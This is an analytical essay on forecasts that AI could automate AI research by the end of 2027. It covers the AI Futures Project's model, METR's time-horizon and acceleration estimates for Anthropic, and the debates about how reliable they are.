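The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to state what a model must be able to do and then estimate the effective compute it would need. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December of that year, forecasts several milestones, starting with an "automated coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

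1. Take the current time horizon and the time it takes to double. One of the authors used a median doubling time of 5.5 months.
2. Choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need. METR has no tasks that long, so the authors assume an imaginary extension of its task set.
3. Work out how much more effective compute would produce that horizon. This depends on whether each doubling needs more or less effective compute than the one before.
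4. Project the growth of effective compute, including any speed-up from AI that already does part of the coding. The same author's median settings put this speed-up at only 1.1x when the model came out.
5. Continue from the automated coder to AI that also has the judgement of the best researchers, and from there to superintelligence.

The threshold is much clearer than "smarter than a high-schooler", but steps 2 and 3 still involve a lot of guesswork. The table uses a simplified version with invented settings to give the year in which models would reach each threshold. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months.

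| Horizon needed | Doublings | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Same time | 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 11.9 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 |

If the doubling time stays constant, setting the threshold at a ten-year task horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays the projected date for automated AI researchers by three years. With the ten-year threshold, a small change in the difficulty of each doubling moves the date by six years. Past data can't settle which threshold is right or how difficult each doubling will be, because no one has measured a horizon close to a working year.

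The model's measure of effective compute also differs from Aschenbrenner's. In the model, effective compute grew 10,000-fold, or 4 OOMs, in the 2.4 years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whereas his rule gives 2.4 OOMs. The model's measure presumably includes much of what he calls unhobbling and leaves out of his count. That makes it a better guide to capability but harder to check, since nobody can calculate it from chips and published methods.

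### Dates and criticisms

The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* did, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published an eight-parameter model, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures model. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI R&D in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which guesses most affect the result, but the guesses are no more certain. Doing 99% of the work also doesn't quite meet Aschenbrenner's standard. If people do the remaining 1% and AI labour is plentiful, the same staff can get through at most a hundred times as much work, because their share becomes the bottleneck.

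Some readers thought the AI Futures model relied too much on a temporary burst of progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. One of the model's creators replied that its range of doubling times allows for this, and that his own median, a doubling every 5.5 months, was slower than the recent trend.

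The same reader argued that the first automated coder might cost too much to use, so it could exist in 2031 but not be worth deploying until 2035. The author answered that the definition of an automated coder includes a limit on cost. He also doubted that labs could gain such abilities just by letting an older model think for longer. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at a horizon of around 10 minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 passed two hours. This is good evidence that, on hard tasks, more thinking time often can't substitute for a better model.

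The more basic problem is that the first threshold concerns only coding. People would still have to choose the questions and interpret the results, and METR's software tasks don't measure how soon AI could do either.

### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI wants a model by March 2028 that can do AI research, including safety research, and says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

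Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI already does. The company divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rates each one every month on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At level 4, Claude "leads": it takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. Claude's share of work at this level, as listed by Globaia, was:

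| Month (2026) | Work that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

In August, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automated. Anthropic produces these ratings with Claude, which is a weakness. The ratings matched those given by staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the scale is hard to apply even for people who do the work.

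Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Claude's share rose by 25 points in five months, and at that rate it would reach 100% around November 2027, close to Todd's date. But a person still approves the work at level 4. The last tasks to reach that level are also likely to be the hardest, so the rise may well slow before the end.

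### How much faster the research goes

AI can speed up research long before it can do the whole job. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa argues that this implies AI coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

His argument depends on how easily code can replace other research work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking up experiments. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their other work, and so only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase means that the link can't be that rigid. The version of the note published by METR (2026) works through two less extreme cases:

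- If code is a poor substitute for other work, the eightfold increase requires coding to become at least 23 times as fast. Researchers then spend most of their time on other work and are 2.75 times as productive overall.
- If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend almost all their time coding. They write only 4.2 times as much code an hour, and nearly twice as many hours of coding account for the rest.

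But more code is not necessarily more valuable. A survey by METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing without it.

Even a real gain in each researcher's productivity may not speed up the whole lab by as much, because research also needs compute. Under the illustrative formula above, making researchers 2.75 times as productive would multiply the lab's output by only √2.75, or about 1.7.

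Experiments on individual programmers haven't settled the matter. In a randomised trial by METR, AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. A follow-up suggested that newer models speed them up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, so the follow-up left out much of the work with the largest gains.

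### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on compute, staffing and algorithmic progress, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

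For part of the estimate, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one line to the scores of models from before October 2025 and another to those since. The first line rises by about 15 points a year and the second by about 29, according to Globaia. The ratio changes with the choice of models and method:

| Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |
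| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9x (95%: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| System card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Other labs' models included | 1.4x |

The last two rows come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR says the lower figure, 1.4x, is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind other labs in 2025, because part of its fast progress since then would be catching up. METR adds that 1.4x understates the acceleration if other labs had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

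METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% applies on a log scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This roughly agrees with Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which, according to thezvi, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more.

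Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's gain in productivity is not the same as the company's.

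The same article lists METR's doubts about its own estimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI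 companies give it access to their models.

METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because Anthropic relied on a small, coarse survey of its staff. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

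Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". This limitation is the most important finding for Aschenbrenner's forecast. A lab can therefore double its pace and still need human researchers.

### A single jump or a feedback loop

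METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

The AI Futures Project fed METR's estimate into its model and published the result on November 10. According to Globaia, all six authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, by which they mean an AI that can do all of a lab's coding and has research judgement as good as that of the lab's best people. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be as fast as METR found.

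Such a large change shows how much the model's dates depend on one uncertain input. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the model gives four to five years' worth of progress in 2027. If the speed-up was a one-off and the new pace holds, 2027 brings about two years' worth. Norman, Landes and Waterman pointed out in the publication *Scheme* that METR's data fit both cases. According to Globaia, the three put superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027 if the jump came from one larger training run and the true speed-up is only 1.2x to 1.5x.

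Anthropic's index is slight evidence for the loop, because Claude's share of the work kept rising through August. But one lab's ratings over six months are weak evidence for such a dramatic forecast. Anthropic calls its analysis highly preliminary and expects it to contain some errors.

### What would count by the end of 2027

Aschenbrenner's definition is stricter than any milestone labs have reported. The forecast comes true if, by the end of 2027, a lab can give an AI system the whole job of a researcher or engineer. The system would have to choose promising questions, run the experiments, recognise when they have failed and carry on for weeks without a person approving each result. That corresponds to level 5 on Anthropic's scale for nearly every task, including deciding what to work on. Level 4 on every task, an automated coder or another doubling of the pace would not be enough.

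Outsiders would also need a way to check whether an AI system could do the work of a researcher. A good test would give the same open research questions to AI systems and human researchers, and have experts judge the studies without knowing which were the AI's. If the experts accepted the AI's work about as often as good researchers' work, the remaining doubts would mostly be about cost and how long the system could keep working.

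The forecast could fail for reasons largely unrelated to capability. Anthropic's chief executive has called for labs to slow down, and the AI Futures dates assume that no one does so deliberately. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.
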